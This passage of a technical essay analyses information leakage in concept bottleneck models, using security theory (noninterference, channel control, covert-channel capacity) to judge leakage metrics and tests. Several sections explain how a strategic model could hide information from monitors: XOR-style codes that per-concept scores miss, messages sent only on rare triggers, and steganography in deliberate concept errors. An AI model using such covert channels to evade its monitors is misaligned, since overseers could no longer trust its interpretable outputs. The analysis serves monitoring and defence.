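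The main evidence for CTL is its correlation with the intervention score. Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit models at six to nine values of λ on each of eight datasets. Three of the datasets are synthetic and come in two versions, one with weak dependence between the concepts and one with strong dependence.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical data, weak dependence | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
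| Numerical data, strong dependence | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites (flat shapes), weak | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strong | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, weak | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strong | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL's correlation with intervention scores is statistically significant at the 5% level on all eight datasets, compared with five for ICL and three for OIS. CTL has a stronger correlation than OIS on every dataset, but ICL's is slightly weaker than OIS's on three. Based on the squared correlations, CTL accounts for about 25% to 70% of the variation in intervention scores. The correlation would probably be weaker among models with similar settings, because λ affects both CTL and intervention scores and ranged over at least a factor of a thousand.

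### What interventions do and do not measure

These correlations are only as informative as the intervention score. Parisini and colleagues treat poor performance after interventions as a sure sign of leakage, but hold that a model that performs well may still leak.

The first claim depends on the encoder having learned its concepts, which the experiments try to ensure. Suppose one concept determines the answer, but the encoder detects it no better than chance. A second concept, which the encoder detects perfectly, matches the answer 90% of the time. The head learns to use only the second concept. Given the true values of both, it is still right 90% of the time, whereas a new head trained on the true values would always be right. The intervention score is therefore 0.1, even though the concept values contain no hidden information.

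Testing a model by replacing every concept at once also reveals little about the effect of correcting only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained models to perform well once a person had corrected all the concepts, and found that correcting only some could still make predictions worse. A clinician with 18 concepts to check is likely to correct only some.

Stronger evidence supports the warning about good performance. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird model whose head received 22 named attributes and 500 unlabeled values. The training loss heavily penalized wrong answers after all 22 attributes were corrected. The model named the right species 73% of the time, compared with 48% for an independently trained model limited to the attributes, and its accuracy rose when it was given correct attribute values. In another experiment, an ordinary network with no concept loss became responsive to interventions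 after training that repeatedly overwrote some of its neurons with true concept values, even though those neurons did not form a bottleneck.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the heads' weights. For a typical species, 4.3 of the 522-value model's five most heavily weighted inputs were also in the independent model's top five, about the same overlap as between two independent models. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore doubts that leakage makes such a model less interpretable. But a similar top five does not show how much the other inputs matter. After several corrections, the 522-value model was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 attributes correct, so a good part of its success came from information that the attributes do not contain. A monitor can learn from interventions that the named concepts have the expected effect, but not that the model's predictions depend only on them.

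*Measuring What Matters*, the 2026 benchmark, uses a more revealing intervention. Its images show two types of fictional robot that differ in body parts such as feet and antennae. In one experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced a model's concept values with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. This corrects no errors, so any change in accuracy comes from the replacement itself. They did this with models that learned from machine-generated concepts or concept labels, and compared the results with those from supplying the true values. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy on the robots that received an intervention.

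| Source of the concepts | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list, labeled by a vision-language model | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by a vision-language model | −5.2 | −5.2 |

Most or all of the harm therefore came from discarding the exact values, not from the corrections. Some of this harm may not be due to lost information, because the procedure also gives the head more extreme inputs than usual by setting each value to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training range.

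### Information beyond all the concepts together

CTL compares each predicted value with its own concept. Makonnen and colleagues instead measure how much the whole set of predicted values reveals about the label to someone who already knows all the true concepts. This is the conditional mutual information I(Y;Ĉ|C), which was 1 bit for the beak value when "hooked beak" was the only concept.

The two approaches can disagree. In the table of four species, the true beak and wings together identify the species, so the conditional measure is zero, while the average CTL is 0.25. CTL is better for checking whether each value represents the concept it is named after, while the conditional measure is better for checking whether the decision can use information outside the concept list.

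In the bird data, H(Y|C) is zero for the voted attributes, so the conditional measure must be zero for every model, however much hidden information its concept values carry. The measure can be informative only with the per-image labels or an incomplete list of attributes.

To estimate the measure, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. The classifiers' average log losses on held-out data estimate H(Y|C) and H(Y|Ĉ,C), and the difference between them is the estimated leakage. This requires calibrated probabilities, so before computing the losses, the researchers rescale each classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right.

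The paper tests the method on artificial data where the leak can be controlled. Each example had 500 or 2,500 features. The first b of them determined the true concepts, and the rest entered the predicted values as hidden information that also influenced the label. Raising b reduced the hidden information, and the estimates fell in nearly every setting, most consistently with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The test shows that the estimates move in the right direction, but not that they are accurate in bits, since the paper does not compare them with a known true value.

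Debole and colleagues use a leakage score that also covers several concepts at once. They sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, then train linear classifiers to predict the label from the first concept, the first two, and so on, once with true concept values and once with predicted ones. The score is the average performance gap between the two, rescaled so that its maximum is 1. It rises when the predicted values of supposedly irrelevant concepts predict the label better than the true values do. The score doesn't require an estimate of mutual information, but it captures only information that a linear classifier can use.

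### When a low score means a bypass

Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL and ICL for four architectures on the robot task, using 12 concepts like those annotators might list after looking at a sample. Each figure comes from a single training run.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic model (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
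| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The two robot types are equally common, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and a CTL of 0.05 means an average of 0.05 extra bits per concept. The energy-based model has by far the lowest leakage scores, but only because its decision does not use the concept values until someone intervenes.

An intervention makes this model predict from the concepts, which exposes the bypass. When Skirzyński and colleagues gave the model its own rounded answers, its accuracy on the affected robots fell by 6 points with the same 12 concepts, and by 40 points or more with the machine-generated concepts and labels. A near-zero CTL is therefore reassuring only if the decision depends on the concept values.

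In the plain model, by contrast, CTL was above zero, but rounding the concept values passed to the head did not change accuracy. The values contained extra information that the head apparently did not use. Because CTL measures only what a receiver could learn from a value, an experiment on the head is needed to show which information it uses.

### A code that no single value reveals

CTL and ICL can both be zero even when the head depends on the concept values and those values together fully determine the label. Let the label y be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let a be an independent bit with the same distribution. If the encoder is deterministic, a could be any irrelevant feature of the image, such as whether the top left corner is brighter than average. One concept value encodes a, and another encodes a XOR y, which is 1 when a and y differ and 0 otherwise.

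| a | y | First value carries | Second value carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. If the second value is 1, y is 0 in one row and 1 in the other, so this value alone gives no information about y. The same holds for the first value, and neither value helps predict the other. Every mutual information term that CTL or ICL computes from the predicted values is therefore zero, and so are both scores. Yet a head that receives both values can determine y with certainty by checking whether they differ, so the pair carries 1 bit of information about the label.

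The concept predictions can remain perfectly accurate. Suppose the two true concepts are independent of each other, of a and of y. The encoder outputs 0.95 or 0.99 when a concept is present and 0.01 or 0.05 when it is absent, and the choice between the two values encodes the bit. Rounding then always recovers the true concept, and CTL and ICL are still zero.

Makonnen and colleagues' measure would be 1 bit in this case if the classifier can learn the rule, because it uses all the values together. The score of Debole and colleagues would be unreliable, since no linear classifier can compute whether two bits differ. OIS would also fail to detect the code, because it tests one value at a time and only for information about other concepts.

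Computer security researchers met this problem long before concept models existed. *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis* (Browne, 1994) describes a system with two secret input bits and three public output bits. Whatever the secret, each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each pair of outputs is equally likely to take any of its four possible combinations, so an analyst who studies the outputs one or two at a time finds only channels of zero capacity. But the probability that an odd number of the three outputs are 1 depends on the secret. It is about 28% for one setting of the inputs and 87.5% for another, so anyone who watches all three outputs for long enough can tell the two settings apart. By the standard formula, the full channel carries up to about 0.29 bits per use.

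Browne distinguishes checking that a list of channels covers every output that could matter from calculating how much the channels carry together. Even a complete list of channels that each have zero capacity alone does not show their joint capacity. Similarly, a monitor may have a CTL score for every concept, but adding or averaging those scores does not give the total leakage.

Checking larger groups soon requires a lot of computation. The 112 bird attributes form 6,216 pairs and 227,920 triples, and a code can be spread over more than three values so that every smaller group shows no leakage. The correlations above suggest that CTL can detect much of the leakage that ordinary training produces, but a strategic sender would have good reason to hide information where CTL can't detect it.

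### Errors of estimation

All these scores are estimated from a limited number of examples, and the errors do not simply average out. For example, soft values rarely repeat exactly, so if every distinct value is treated as its own category, each will be paired with just one label. The values will then appear to identify the label completely, even if they are random.

Sorting the values into bins reduces the error but does not remove it. With r bins, s possible labels and N examples, estimating mutual information from counts inflates it by roughly (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. For 200 bird species and a test set of 5,894 photographs, the inflation is about 0.22 bits with ten bins, but only about 0.02 bits for the true concept, which has two values. Because of this difference, a value that leaks nothing could appear to leak about 0.2 bits, or a CTL of about 0.025.

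Parisini and colleagues avoid bins by using the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which works from the distances between each data point and its nearest neighbors. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also uses nearest neighbors, on held-out data, to check whether a group of deliberately varied models leaks more than usual. These estimators are also biased, by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions, so Parisini and colleagues compare concept vectors only with others of the same size. They do not, for example, subtract the estimate for a yes-or-no concept from the estimate for a 16-number vector. Their finding that hard models score near zero does not show that the scores of soft models are reliable, because hard predictions and true concepts are both binary and their biases largely cancel.

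The cutoff at zero adds an upward bias. If the estimated difference for a leak-free concept fluctuates around zero, the cutoff sets negative estimates to zero and keeps positive ones. For normally distributed errors, the average over such concepts is then about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the errors, and including more concepts does not reduce it.

Classifiers used as probes, by contrast, tend to underestimate the information present. A probe that predicts the label from the concept values has an expected log loss at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty about the label, so H(Y) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information. A weak probe gives a low bound. In the XOR example, a linear probe would give a bound of zero, although the true figure is 1 bit.

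Makonnen and colleagues subtract one such loss from another, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The estimate is too high if the classifier given only the true concepts is poor, and too low if the classifier also given the predicted values is poor. It can even be negative, which is impossible for real information. Their experiments produced negative estimates only in the smallest dataset setting.

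A probe's results depend as much on its training examples as on its form. Skirzyński and colleagues left some foot shapes out of the robot images used to train concept embedding models, then tested if the models still recorded whether those feet were pointed or flat. A probe trained on robots with the new feet recovered the answer at least 99% of the time in all four models. A probe of the same type, trained on the familiar feet and applied to the new ones, was right 90%, 58%, 48% and 30% of the time in the four models. In the model where it scored 48%, an auditor with only that probe would have concluded that the information was absent, although the other probe recovered it perfectly.

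## Noninterference as a rule for what may pass

Leakage scores measure what a trained encoder sent on one set of examples. A designer may prefer a pass-or-fail rule that covers every possible input. The best-known rule of this kind is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined for multi-user computer systems in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. Because the rule concerns only what users see, it also covers covert channels that nobody has listed.

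### Deleting a user's commands

Goguen and Meseguer model the system as a machine with states. Each command can move the machine to a new state, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. Let w be a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who issued it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. The purge function P_G(w) deletes every command in w that came from a member of group G. The group does not interfere with u if

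out(w, u) = out(P_G(w), u) for every sequence w.

The rule compares what happened with what would have happened if the members of G had never touched the machine.

Even a shared printer with only two states, idle and busy, can violate noninterference. One user, High, works with secret data and can issue the command "print", which makes the printer busy. Another user, Low, sees only a light that is on when the printer is busy. If the sequence w consists of one "print" command from High, Low sees the light on. Purging High's commands leaves an empty sequence, and the light stays off. High therefore interferes with Low and can send a bit by printing or not printing, even though no document reaches Low.

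### Checking one step at a time

The definition covers infinitely many sequences, so nobody can check them one by one. The unwinding theorem replaces them with three conditions on single steps. In the version that Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, proves, an analyst first sorts the machine's states, separately for each user, into groups that look alike to that user. The machine satisfies noninterference if:

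- States that look alike to a user give that user the same output (output consistency).
- States that look alike to a user still look alike after the same command (step consistency).
- A command from anyone who must not interfere with a user leaves the state looking the same to that user (local respect).

We can see why this works by running the full sequence and the purged one on two machines that start in the same state. When the full sequence reaches a command that the purge deleted, only one machine moves, and local respect keeps the two looking alike to the user. When both machines carry out the same command, step consistency keeps them looking alike. At the end, output consistency guarantees that the user sees the same output from both.

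Adding a third state to the printer shows why step consistency is necessary. High's command now puts the job in a queue, and the light stays off. The printer becomes busy only if Low presses "refresh" while a job is waiting. If the analyst groups "idle" with "queued", output consistency and local respect both hold, because High's command has no immediate effect that Low can see. Step consistency fails, because "refresh" leaves an idle printer idle but makes a queued one busy, which reveals High's command to Low after a delay. Putting "idle" and "queued" in separate groups doesn't help, since High's command then breaks local respect. Rushby also proves a converse, that every machine that satisfies noninterference has some grouping that meets all three conditions, so a machine with no such grouping leaks.

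### The encoder has to influence the head

The plain noninterference rule does not fit a concept bottleneck. If it forbids the encoder to interfere with the head, deleting everything the encoder does must leave the decision unchanged, so the model must give the same answer for every photograph. The rule could instead permit the encoder to interfere, but then it would not restrict the encoder at all.

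Rushby found the same difficulty in a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Messages arrive in plain text at the device's Red side. Their bodies pass through an encryption unit, the Crypto. Their headers have to stay readable so that the network can route them, so they take a second path, the Bypass. The Black side puts the headers and encrypted bodies back together and sends them out. (Rushby's Bypass is a permitted path, unlike a bypass in a concept model.)

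If ⇝ means "may interfere with", the policy is

Red ⇝ Crypto, Red ⇝ Bypass, Crypto ⇝ Black, Bypass ⇝ Black, but not Red ⇝ Black.

The relation is intransitive, because Red may influence the Crypto and the Crypto may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly. Rushby calls such a policy channel control. Under the plain rule, "not Red ⇝ Black" would mean that Red's activity must not affect Black at all, even though every message comes from Red.

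Rushby's solution uses a revised purge function that Haigh and Young had introduced in 1987. It deletes one of Red's actions only if no later action by the Crypto or the Bypass could have carried its effect to Black. It keeps Red's action in the sequence "Red, Crypto, Black" but deletes it in "Red, Black" and in "Crypto, Red, Black", where the Crypto acted too early to pass anything on. Black's output must then be the same with and without the deleted actions. The only change to the unwinding theorem is that step consistency now applies just to states that look alike to both the user and the part of the system that is acting, so the Crypto can change what Black sees based on what the Crypto sees.

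An example from Rushby shows what the revised rule can detect. Registers u, v and x all start at 0. Part U sets u to 1, part V sets v to 2, part W stores the sum of u and v in x, and part X outputs x. U and V may influence X only through W. In a faulty version, X outputs the sum of u and v directly. After U, V and W act, both versions output 3, so an ordinary run does not distinguish them. If U and V act but W never does, the correct version outputs 0 and the faulty one still outputs 3.

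The matching experiment on a concept model is to hold the concept values fixed, change the photograph and see whether the decision changes. The decision can change if the model has a bypass, f(ĉ, ψ(x)), but not if it has the form f(ĉ).

### What channel control certifies

The parts of the controller correspond to the parts of a concept model as follows.

| Encryption controller | Concept model |
|---|---|
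| Red side | Encoder |
| Crypto and Bypass | Concept layer |
| Black side | Head |
| No direct line from Red to Black | No path around the bottleneck |

A plain concept bottleneck satisfies this policy by construction, but the energy-based model in the robot experiments does not. A concept embedding model satisfies it only if the analyst counts its vectors, as well as its scores, as part of the concept layer.

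The policy does not restrict what travels along the permitted paths. If the Crypto copied every message without encrypting it, the controller would still comply. Rushby acknowledges in a footnote that specifying what the Crypto and the Bypass must do is a separate problem. An encoder that outputs 0.9 for species A and 0.8 for species B also complies, and so would one that hid the whole photograph in the later digits of a single concept value.

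An earlier paper, Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), addressed this problem for the same kind of device. Rushby considered the Red software too large and complex to verify, so he placed a "censor" on the path for headers to check that whatever passes looks like a legitimate header and not like raw message text. He expected a fairly simple censor to reduce the illicit traffic to an acceptable level, but not to stop it. A program that can choose between two valid headers can still send a bit. Concept values are more like these headers than like the encrypted bodies, because people have to be able to read them and a value in the proper format can still carry a message.

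Later work has tightened channel control without closing this gap. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) notes the criticism that the revised purge permits some flows that the policy seems to forbid, and compares stricter alternatives, one of which lets a go-between pass on only what it has itself observed. In van der Meyden's example, a go-between D can test whether H has acted and can then tell L. This satisfies the stricter definition because L learns of the action only after D has. A concept layer that holds details of the whole photograph has "observed" them in this sense, so it may pass them all on.

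### A rule for the contents

A rule for the contents has to say which differences between photographs may affect the concept values. Let c(x) be the true concepts of input x and g(x) the encoder's output. The strict rule is

if c(x) = c(x′), then g(x) = g(x′).

In other words, someone who knew only the true concepts could work out the encoder's output. If the encoder adds random noise, its outputs for x and x′ must have the same distribution, but they need not match on every run. If Z is the concept values, X the input and C the true concepts, the condition is I(Z;X|C) = 0. This is the minimality condition of Almudévar and colleagues, applied to all the concepts together instead of one at a time.

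The rule for what a concept bottleneck may pass has the same form as noninterference. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* expresses Goguen and Meseguer's rule approximately as the requirement that, once we know the public inputs so far, learning the secret inputs must not change the probability of any public output. In a concept model, the true concepts correspond to the public inputs and the rest of the photograph to the secret ones. Jonathan Millen proved that noninterference implies zero information flow, which links the rule explicitly to information theory.

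With "hooked beak" as the only concept, the four-species code violates the strict rule because species A and B both have hooked beaks but get different values. The XOR code, which CTL and ICL did not detect, also violates the rule because its values vary between photographs with the same true concepts.

The rule becomes weaker when the concept list is long. If "black wings" is added to the list, no two of the four species share both concepts, so the encoder may use the beak value to identify the species. A stricter version that treats each concept separately would still reject the code, because it requires the same beak value whenever the true beak is the same. In the bird data, the voted attributes identify the species, so the rule for all concepts together allows any of the 112 values to reveal it and forbids only differences in those values between photographs of the same species.

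### Releasing part of a secret

In security research, declassification is the deliberate release of part of a secret, as when a company publishes the average of its confidential salaries. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the many proposed rules for declassification by whether they govern what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, or when.

Their basic example of a "what" rule is a program that may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even. The program must produce the same visible output for any two secrets with the same parity. The strict rule for concept values has the same form, with "the same true concepts" in place of "the same parity". Plain noninterference treats all secrets as equivalent, so nothing may pass. If each secret is equivalent only to itself, everything may pass. A concept list falls somewhere between these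 extremes, and each added concept permits the encoder to reveal more.

Sabelfeld and Sands classify channel control as a "where" rule, which restricts where information may be released. A concept bottleneck also needs a "what" rule, which restricts what information may be released. In one of their examples, a program has permission to release the square of a secret number through a specially marked statement. It instead releases the square through an ordinary statement and never reaches the marked one. The program still satisfies a "what" rule called delimited release, because an observer learns only the square. Similarly, a bypass that carried only the true concepts would satisfy a "what" rule, but the decision would not depend on the values that the monitor reads.

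A second example shows how a permitted release can hide another one. A program is allowed to release a hash of a password, a scrambled version meant to be hard to reverse. If no other password has the same hash, the program can also print the password itself without breaking delimited release, since any two secrets with the same hash are the same password. Delimited release therefore fails Sabelfeld and Sands's principle of non-occlusion, under which a permitted release must not mask other leaks. Similarly, permission to reveal all the voted bird attributes masks a leak of the species.

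The example also shows that the rule limits which information passes without ensuring that the reported concepts are accurate. An encoder that always reported hooked beaks as straight and straight ones as hooked would comply, so a monitor still has to check concept accuracy. The rule also lets a reader draw further conclusions from permitted information, a problem Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside. If tumor grade is correlated with whether a cancer has spread, a reader can learn something about the spread from an accurate grade.

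### Why a single run cannot show a violation

Suppose a monitor sees a photograph of a hooked beak and a concept value of 0.8. This observation alone cannot show that the encoder breaks the strict rule, because an encoder that gave 0.8 to every hooked beak would comply. The monitor can detect a violation only if another photograph with the same true concepts gets a different value, such as 0.9.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) builds a general theory around this difference. Some security rules apply to each run of a system separately. For example, if a system may not write to the network after reading a file, a log of a single run is enough to prove that it broke the rule. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, a requirement on the whole set of runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another. A monitor therefore cannot establish that the concept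 values of one decision break the rule by reading those values alone.

Two runs are enough to prove that an encoder without randomness violates the rule. Rules that two finite runs can refute belong to a class called 2-safety, and a technique called self-composition turns them into ordinary checks on a single program. The analyst joins two copies of a program into one larger program, gives the copies the same public inputs but possibly different secrets, and checks that their public outputs agree. For an encoder, the larger program would take two photographs, and the analyst would check that the concept values match whenever the true concepts do.

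Random encoders are harder to test. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, without specifying how it chooses among the three. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule that the secret must not affect which outputs are possible. But if it makes each choice a third of the time, its output matches the secret two times in three, and an observer learns something about the secret. Detecting this leak requires running the system many times for each value of the secret and comparing how often each output occurs. A system that always outputs the secret does only what the original could do, yet it leaks the whole bit. Showing that an encoder could avoid leaking therefore gives little assurance, because it may later settle on a code that reveals the secret.

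### Testing pairs of inputs

These ideas suggest a practical test using two inputs, found or made, that have the same true concepts but differ in something else, such as the species or the background. The tester runs both through the encoder and compares the resulting concept values. If the values differ, the encoder is letting extra information through. The tester can then give each set of values to the head, and if the decision changes, the head is using that information.

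Rendered scenes suit the test best, because the tester can rotate an object without changing anything on the concept list. Some models would fail the test. Almudévar and colleagues found that the concept values contained more information about orientation than the true concepts did, which would be impossible if all scenes with the same true concepts produced the same distribution of values.

With photographs, the tester can compare natural pairs or edit an image, and editing gives clearer evidence about causes. McLean describes a system that writes every entry to a secret audit file before copying it to a public one. The public file matches the earlier contents of the secret file, although the secret file has no influence on it. Similarly, an encoder that responds to a bird's body shape may produce values that predict whether there is water in the background, because waterbirds have characteristic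 shapes. If the tester replaces the water with grass and the values stay the same, the encoder was not using the water, though its response to body shape may still break the rule.

A single failed pair proves that a deterministic encoder breaks the rule, but the test cannot prove that an encoder complies, however many pairs pass. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs would fail. This bound is useful for leakage from ordinary training, which tends to affect many inputs, but it does little to rule out a strategic model that sends its message only when a rare signal appears in the image.

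The tester also has to know the true concepts, because two photographs with identical voted bird labels may show different things, and an encoder that correctly reports the difference would fail the test. Even accurate labels can be too coarse. Two beaks may both be correctly labeled "hooked" although one curves more than the other, and the values 0.9 and 0.8 may express that difference. The strict rule counts this as a violation because the concept list has no entry for the degree of curvature.

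Soft values cause a further problem because two different photographs will almost never produce exactly the same real number. A tester could allow a tolerance of, say, 0.02, but a code can fit inside it. An encoder that outputs 0.99 for A and 0.98 for B would pass, and a suitably trained head could tell them apart. Even if the present head ignores such differences, a different head could use them.

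### Honest mistakes break the rule too

Rounding the values to 0 or 1 removes this difficulty but leaves a more basic one. Suppose an encoder correctly reports a hooked beak in sunlight but mistakes one in shadow for a straight beak. The reported value changes while the true concept stays the same, so the encoder breaks the strict rule, even though nobody designed a code and the head may not use the mistake. A deterministic encoder complies only if it always gives the same answer, right or wrong, for each combination of true concepts.

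We can calculate how much information such mistakes contribute. If the encoder is deterministic, the photograph determines the reported value, so I(Z;X|C) equals H(Z|C), the uncertainty about the reported value given the true concept. For one yes-or-no concept with an error rate of 3.4%, the average for the independent and sequential bird models, this is about 0.21 bits if both true values have the same error rate. Over 112 attributes, the total could reach 24 bits if the errors were independent, while 7.6 bits are enough to name one of 200 species. Real errors tend to occur together, which lowers the total. Much of the information may also be of no use to the head, but the strict rule does not distinguish between useful and useless information.

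Random flips at the same rate would leave I(Z;X|C) at zero. But errors in trained image classifiers usually have causes in the image, such as poor light or an unusual pose, so a realistic encoder will break the strict rule. Training methods that penalize the extra information can reduce it, but a designer still has to decide how many bits are acceptable.

The other option is to loosen the rule. A designer could group photographs by what they show of the relevant part, rather than by their true concepts, and require the same beak value whenever the visible beak looks the same. An encoder could then output 0.6 for a beak in shadow without breaking the rule, and a tester could check the rule by changing everything except the beak. But the exact outline of a beak may be enough to identify the species. If the beaks of species A and B differ slightly in shape, the looser rule allows the encoder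 to output 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other, and the head can again distinguish them.

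## How much hidden information a bottleneck can carry

A designer who has to tolerate an encoder's ordinary errors needs to know how much hidden information such errors could carry. A pass-or-fail rule cannot measure that amount.

### From a rule to a number of bits

*Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) connects noninterference with Shannon's theory of communication. Millen treats a multi-user computer as a channel from one user, X, to another, Y. One use of the channel, called a trial, ends when Y next sees an output. The input is the whole sequence of commands that X issues during the trial, and the noise comes from V, the commands that everyone else issues. Millen proves that if X does not interfere with Y, and X's commands are independent of V, then I(X;Y) = 0.

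The proof relies on noninterference, which means that deleting X's commands never changes what Y sees. V alone therefore determines the output. If X's commands are independent of V, they are also independent of the output, so the output carries no information about them. The theorem needs this independence condition because X's commands might happen to match those of a user whom Y is allowed to observe. Y would then learn about X's commands even though they had no effect on the output.

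The converse does not hold, and Millen shows this with a machine that has two states, 0 and 1. Each user can only flip the state, and Y sees the current state. One flip by X changes what Y sees, so X interferes with Y. But how much Y can learn depends on the other users. If q is the probability that they flip the state an even number of times during a trial, the capacity from X to Y is 1 − h(q) bits per trial, where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. The channel carries one bit per trial if Y knows what the other users did, because Y can then work out from the state whether X flipped it an odd or even number of times. It carries nothing if Y does not know and the other users are equally likely to make an odd or even number of flips. Millen calls noninterference pessimistic because it allows for an observer who knows or controls every other input.

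A concept value can work in the same way. Suppose the encoder sends a hidden bit by reporting the beak correctly for 0 and incorrectly for 1. A monitor can read the bit by comparing the reported value with the beak in the photograph. A head that receives only this value does not know the true beak shape. If half of all birds have hooked beaks, the head learns nothing about the bit. If only 5% do, most reports of a hooked beak are false, and the channel can carry 1 − h(0.05), or about 0.71 bits. This may help explain why leaked information in the bird models went mainly into attributes that few birds have.

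A head usually receives many concept values, and some may help predict the true values of others. A safe bound should therefore assume, as noninterference does, that the receiver has access to the true concept values.

### Counting the possible signals

The simplest bound holds however the model was trained. A list of k hard concepts has 2ᵏ possible patterns, so its entropy is at most k bits, and it can carry at most k bits of information about the input. For the bird model, this limit is 112 bits per photograph. Naming one of 200 equally likely species takes log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits, so eight hard values could identify the species if they did not also have to describe the bird.

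Soft values raise the limit. If the head receives each concept as a 32-bit number, the 112 values could carry 3,584 bits, about 470 times as much as identifying the species requires. That is 448 bytes, enough for a short paragraph of plain text but not for an ordinary photograph. The worst case, in which a single concept value stores the entire input, therefore requires numbers with far more digits.

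The count assumes that the encoder ignores the concept labels and that the head can distinguish every possible number. Neither is true of a trained model, so 3,584 bits is a poor estimate of what it leaks. But it is an upper limit for every encoder, including a strategic one that changes its code after testing. Rounding the values before they reach the head reduces this limit by a factor of 32. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) proves a related result for signals that a receiver reads only by meaning. Grouping synonymous signals together never increases the hidden capacity if the sender can change the meaning no more freely than the signal itself.

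### What accurate concepts leave over

A better bound uses the fact that the concept values have to be mostly right. Let C be the true concepts, Ĉ the hard values that the encoder reports, and X the input. The extra information in the reported values is I(Ĉ;X|C), the quantity that the strict rule requires to be zero. If eⱼ is the error rate for concept j, and e is the average over all k concepts, then

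I(Ĉ;X|C) ≤ H(Ĉ|C) ≤ Σⱼ H(Ĉⱼ|Cⱼ) ≤ Σⱼ h(eⱼ) ≤ k·h(e).

The first step holds because the reported values cannot reveal more than the uncertainty that remains about them once the true concepts are known. The second holds because the uncertainty about a list is at most the sum of the uncertainties about its members. The third holds because, once we know the true value of a hard concept, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the encoder got it wrong, which has entropy at most h(eⱼ). The last holds because h rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the sum of the h(eⱼ) is largest when a fixed number of errors is spread evenly over the concepts. Since h rises until one half, the bound also holds if e is only an upper limit on the average error rate, as long as that limit is at most one half.

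For the 112 bird attributes, the bound works out as follows.

| Average error rate | Wrong values per photograph | Most extra information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.3 bits |
| 0.82% | 0.9 | 7.7 bits |
| 3.4% | 3.8 | 24 bits |
| 5% | 5.6 | 32 bits |

An encoder with 95% concept accuracy could therefore have room for about 32 extra bits, more than four times the number needed to identify the species. An error rate of about 0.8%, or fewer than one wrong attribute per photograph on average, leaves enough room to encode the species. If the true attributes narrow the choice to ten species, identifying the right one takes another 3.3 bits, which fit within an error rate of about 0.3%.

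The bound can also be far too high, because real mistakes tend to occur together. If an encoder reproduces the voted bird labels perfectly and the per-image labels are treated as the true concepts, about 18% of the reported values are wrong, and the bound for that error rate is 76 bits. But the species determines all the voted labels, so the reported values can carry at most 7.64 bits. Those bits are still enough to identify the species, even when the visible attributes are not.

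On these figures, even fairly accurate binary values leave room for many extra bits, so binary values alone do not guarantee that a hard model is free of leakage. Training also matters, because independent training doesn't reward the encoder for mistakes that help identify the species, and the head has no opportunity to learn what those mistakes mean.

Sequential training removes the second safeguard, because the head can learn from patterns in the encoder's errors. Joint training removes both, because any method that lets the task loss change the encoder can also reward informative mistakes. Rounding gives gradient descent no useful slope, so training hard models jointly requires a workaround, but the workaround doesn't prevent this problem. A designer who wants to rely on hard concepts should therefore check how the encoder and head were trained, as well as whether the values are binary.

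### Whether an encoder could use all of this room

The bound assumes a receiver that has the true concepts and can tell which reported values are wrong. The theory of information hiding shows that a head can still read a message hidden in the mistakes, even though it receives only the reported values.

In that theory, a sender hides a message by altering an existing signal, called the cover, within a limit on how far the result may differ from the original. For a concept model, the cover is the list of true concept values and the limit is the error rate. O'Sullivan and Moulin (2003), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, derived the capacity of such channels and found cases in which it is the same whether or not the receiver knows the cover. *Steganographic Codes* describes the hiding capacity as the largest conditional entropy the sender can achieve within the limit.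 For binary values with an average error rate of e and no added noise, this is h(e) bits per value, the same amount as in the bound.

Wang and Moulin show in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that when the cover resembles a series of fair coin tosses, codes built from linear equations approach h(e) bits per toss as the series gets longer, even though the receiver never sees the cover. Keeping the signal's statistics unchanged doesn't reduce capacity for these covers, but it does for some others.

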